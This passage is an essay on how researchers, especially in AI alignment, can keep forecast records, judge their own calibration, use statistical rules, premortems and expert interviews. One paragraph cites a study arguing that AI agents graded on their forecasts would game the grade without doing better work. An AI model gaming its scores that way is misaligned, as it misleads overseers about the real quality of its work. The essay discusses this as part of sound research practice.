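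She can collect forecasts faster by predicting the results of other people's projects as well as her own. If she and ten colleagues each finish four projects a year, she can make 44 forecasts a year and reach 194 in under four and a half years. She also can't make her forecasts about colleagues' projects come true by working harder. However, she will know less about those projects than about her own, so forecasting them measures a somewhat different skill.

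A researcher could also split a slow question into quick ones that can be scored sooner. "Will this project succeed?" might become "Will the effect appear in a small model by Friday?" and "Will two people who label the same transcripts agree on 80% of them?" But a good record on the quick questions doesn't prove she can judge the slow one, because someone can be right about every pilot experiment and still pick a research question that doesn't matter.

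### Whether keeping score improves judgment

People in forecasting tournaments, who learned the outcomes and received scores, became skilled at short-range political questions. The evidence from AI agents is less encouraging. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes agents that had to write down a predicted score range before each attempt at a task. The actual score fell within that range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the system, and most of the misses were worse than predicted. The agents' forecasts did not improve over a run, and a version that made no predictions did just as well at the task.

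*The Little Scientist* also argues that grading the agents on their forecasts would probably not help, because they would then optimise the grade as well as the task, and could raise the grade without doing better work. A researcher could do something similar if her manager rewards a low Brier score, by running experiments whose results she can foresee. It is probably wiser for her to keep the record of her forecasts for herself, or for her team to use it when choosing whose judgment to follow on a question.

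A record of a researcher's predictions can be useful even if her hunches never improve. If she learns that her 80% predictions come true 60% of the time, she can say 60% whenever she feels 80% sure.

### Whether researchers know which hunches to trust

Kahneman and Klein say that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) report a finding in *SciPredict* that seems to contradict this. They wrote 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and gave them to specialists in the matching subfields, about three-quarters of whom had doctorates. The specialists were right only about 20% of the time.

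The specialists also rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. Since they were right about 20% of the time overall, the most predictable group made up at most about a quarter of their answers. They could tell which results they were able to predict, and they knew these were a minority.

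This conflicts less with Kahneman and Klein than it appears to. They advise judging an intuition by the environment. The specialists' rating does roughly that, since it concerns how predictable the result is rather than how sure the specialist feels. But this can't be the full explanation, because ordinary confidence also tracked accuracy in the study. The natural sciences may be a favourable setting. A chemist who knows that a well-established principle settles a question has good reason to be sure, as do Klein's structural engineers.

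The mix of questions probably helped too. Language models also did better on the questions that specialists had rated as predictable, so the ratings partly separated easy questions from hard ones. An alignment researcher choosing between two equally plausible training methods doesn't have a mix of easy and hard questions to tell apart. Sehwag and colleagues left out computational fields, so the result may not hold for experiments on AI models.

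In another study, the more confident researchers were, the worse their forecasts tended to be. For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 cancer researchers to forecast whether other laboratories would reproduce the findings of six prominent studies in mice. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats with known results did. The researchers' average Brier score across all their forecasts was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

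That result is also limited because we can't learn much about confidence in general from five outcomes. All five repeats failed, so anyone who was sure of the published findings was wrong every time. If all five had succeeded, the same people might have looked excellent. The failures do show how badly a whole field can be wrong at once.

Whether confidence tracks accuracy therefore seems to vary from one kind of judgment to another, and a researcher can test her own with little effort. Next to each probability, she can rate from 1 to 5 how predictable she thinks the result is without running the experiment. After a hundred or so entries, she can compare her accuracy at each rating. If accuracy rises steeply with the rating, she can skip some of the experiments she rates 5 and spend the time on the others. An AI assistant may not be able to supply this rating for her. The models tested in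 *SciPredict*, the newest of which were from late 2025 or so, were right about 20% of the time whether or not they rated a result as predictable.

### When a formula should replace the hunch

Once a researcher has a long record, she may find that a simple formula predicts better than she does. The evidence for this goes back to Paul Meehl's 1954 monograph, which reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians with statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as success at university, violence and reoffending. The rules nearly always predicted better, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

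In 2000, Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons, most of them from psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians did better in eight. When the two are about equal, the rule is still the better choice because it is usually cheaper and faster. But the meta-analysis excluded studies of non-human outcomes such as weather, so its results aren't direct evidence about predicting how AI models behave.

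Kahneman and Klein take these results as evidence about environments more than about people. They argue that people usually find a strong, simple cue if they have enough practice and quick feedback. Rules do better than people when the cues are weak, because statistical methods can detect faint patterns and apply them consistently. Rules also do better in settings so predictable that the main risk is a lapse of attention.

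Making a judge more consistent can be enough to make her more accurate. In a 1970 study, Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated that clinician's judgments, then compared the two on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied, because it applied the same rule every time. Building the formula doesn't require knowing any outcomes, so the method is attractive for judgments whose feedback is slow. But the formula copies the judge's prejudices along with her knowledge, and it works only if she judges many cases from the same list of cues.

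Kahneman and Klein set five conditions for building a rule. A developer forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning could plausibly meet most of them, and Chen, Lee and colleagues have already published a formula for such forecasts. A research group choosing next year's project would meet hardly any of the five conditions.

| Condition | Side effects of fine-tuning | Choice of project |
|---|---|---|
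| Confidence that the list of cues is adequate | Four signals predicted well on models and datasets that were new to the formula | Researchers don't agree on what to look for |
| An outcome that people can measure reliably | Test scores before and after training | Success may take years to judge |
| A body of similar cases | Thousands of combinations of model, dataset and misbehaviour | Few cases, all different |
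| Benefits that justify the cost | Likely, for a developer who trains models often | Doubtful, with only a few decisions a year |
| Little chance that change will make the rule obsolete | Uncertain, since new models arrive every few months | Uncertain, since the important questions change |

Kahneman and Klein warn that people become passive and less alert once an algorithm makes the decisions. A team that screens its training data with a formula, even a good one, should therefore keep recording its members' own forecasts for some datasets. If those forecasts become more accurate than the formula's, the models have probably changed.

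A fine-tuned language model can be an alternative to both researchers' hunches and hand-written formulas. Wen and colleagues' model beat a panel of experts at comparing pairs of methods, but the test had too few pairs to be conclusive. A team could record such a model's predictions alongside its researchers' and follow whichever forecaster does best on each kind of question.

### Holding a premortem

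When a team can't score a judgment soon enough, it can at least look hard for reasons the judgment might be wrong. Klein's premortem is a short meeting to do this before the team commits to a plan. The team goes over the plan and imagines that it has failed, and everyone takes two minutes to write down reasons for the failure. A facilitator then goes around the table collecting the reasons, starting with the leader.

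The method relies on a 1989 finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain than when asked what might happen. Teams also tend to stop voicing objections once they are committed to a plan, and this method makes doubt respectable by telling everyone to object.

Suppose five researchers are about to spend three months training a model not to deceive its users. In the premortem, the leader writes that the benchmark measured polite phrasing instead of honesty. Another writes that the model learned to hedge every answer, and a third that the method worked only on the small model. The team could turn each of these into an entry in the record, such as "On a second deception benchmark, the method will achieve less than half the improvement it achieved on ours: 60%." The second benchmark might take an afternoon to run, so the team should run it in the first week.

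The 1989 finding shows that people produce more objections this way, but not that they then make better decisions. Some of the objections will be wrong. A team that records its premortems can count how many of the imagined failures happened and check whether the project failed in a way nobody had imagined.

### Interviewing an expert about her cues

Some researchers have good hunches but can't pass them on. Interviews about specific incidents can help, as they did with the neonatal nurses. Psychologists in Klein's tradition call this method cognitive task analysis.

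An alignment team could interview a colleague who is unusually good at sensing that a model is misaligned. The interviewer would choose one occasion when she was right and go through the transcripts with her in the order she first read them, asking where she first felt uneasy, what she had expected to read there, and what would have reassured her. He would then do the same for an occasion when she was wrong. She might eventually notice that she becomes suspicious when a model justifies an action before anyone has questioned it.

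So far this is only a guess about a cue, and people can sincerely name cues that they never used. The team should test it on new transcripts from models with planted flaws and from healthy ones, since healthy models also have odd habits. Suppose that unprompted justification appears in 30 of 50 transcripts from flawed models and in 10 of 50 from healthy ones, making it three times as common in flawed models. If a reader thought beforehand that a model had a 10% chance of being flawed, seeing this sign in one transcript should raise her estimate to 25%. That is enough to justify reading further, but not to conclude that the model is flawed. Even so, the sign could be useful to new team members, who could learn it in a minute.

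### How a good record can mislead

A researcher can keep a careful record of predictions and still learn the wrong thing from it if the predictions are vague, like the claim that fine-tuning can have strange side effects. AI systems make vague predictions too. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), an AI forecaster explaining its expectations in its own way said how large the effect would be in only one case out of 60. When asked for a size, it gave one in 59 out of 60. Even a specific question can be ambiguous. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman admit that forecasters could read their question about the size of the replicated effects in different ways, and the answers varied widely.

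The trial leaders' forecasts are a good model because they had clear outcomes. Anyone could check whether each trial recruited its full target and whether it closed by the date in the public register. An alignment researcher can be just as strict by naming the test, the threshold and the date.

Easy questions can also inflate a record. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, studied predictions of A/B tests, in which a website shows each visitor one of two versions of a page at random and counts which version sells more. Dooskin, who works for a company that sells such predictions, warns that high accuracy figures in his industry often mean nothing. In catalogues of past tests, the new version usually wins, so always picking it is right about 75% to 85% of the time. In one set of 33 tests, his company's AI judge was unanimous and was right 75.8% of the time. Always picking the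 new version would have been right 93.9% of the time, and the judge was wrong all six times it picked the old one.

*Predictive Credit* gives a similar example on a smaller scale. The forecaster correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 65 of 111 cases, while always predicting an improvement would have been right in 64. Most new ideas in alignment research fail, so a researcher who always predicts failure will often build up an excellent record without knowing anything about the ideas. Researchers can guard against this by recording a forecast for every experiment they run, not only the ones they feel sure about, and by comparing their score with what they would have got by always predicting the same outcome.

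Finally, a person who judges the outcome of her own prediction will tend to be generous. Medical researchers have measured a similar effect by comparing trials in which assessors knew which patients had received the treatment with trials in which they did not. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no difference when it pooled all types of outcome. But when a yes-or-no outcome depended on the assessor's opinion, treatments looked considerably better if the assessor knew who had received them. On average, a treatment that really cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20% would seem to cut them by about half. That estimate comes from a single study, but *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, also concluded that assessors who know who was treated probably overstate the benefits.

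A prediction like "The model's answers became more honest" leaves much more room for generous scoring than "The score rose by five points." If a researcher needs to make a prediction like the first, a colleague who doesn't know her forecast should read the answers in random order, without knowing which came from the trained model, and judge them against criteria the two wrote down in advance. Asking the colleague whether the prediction seems right is no substitute for this. In Dooskin's study, 15 experts predicted which web pages would win. They agreed with one another far more often than chance would explain, but their predictions matched the real results no better than chance.
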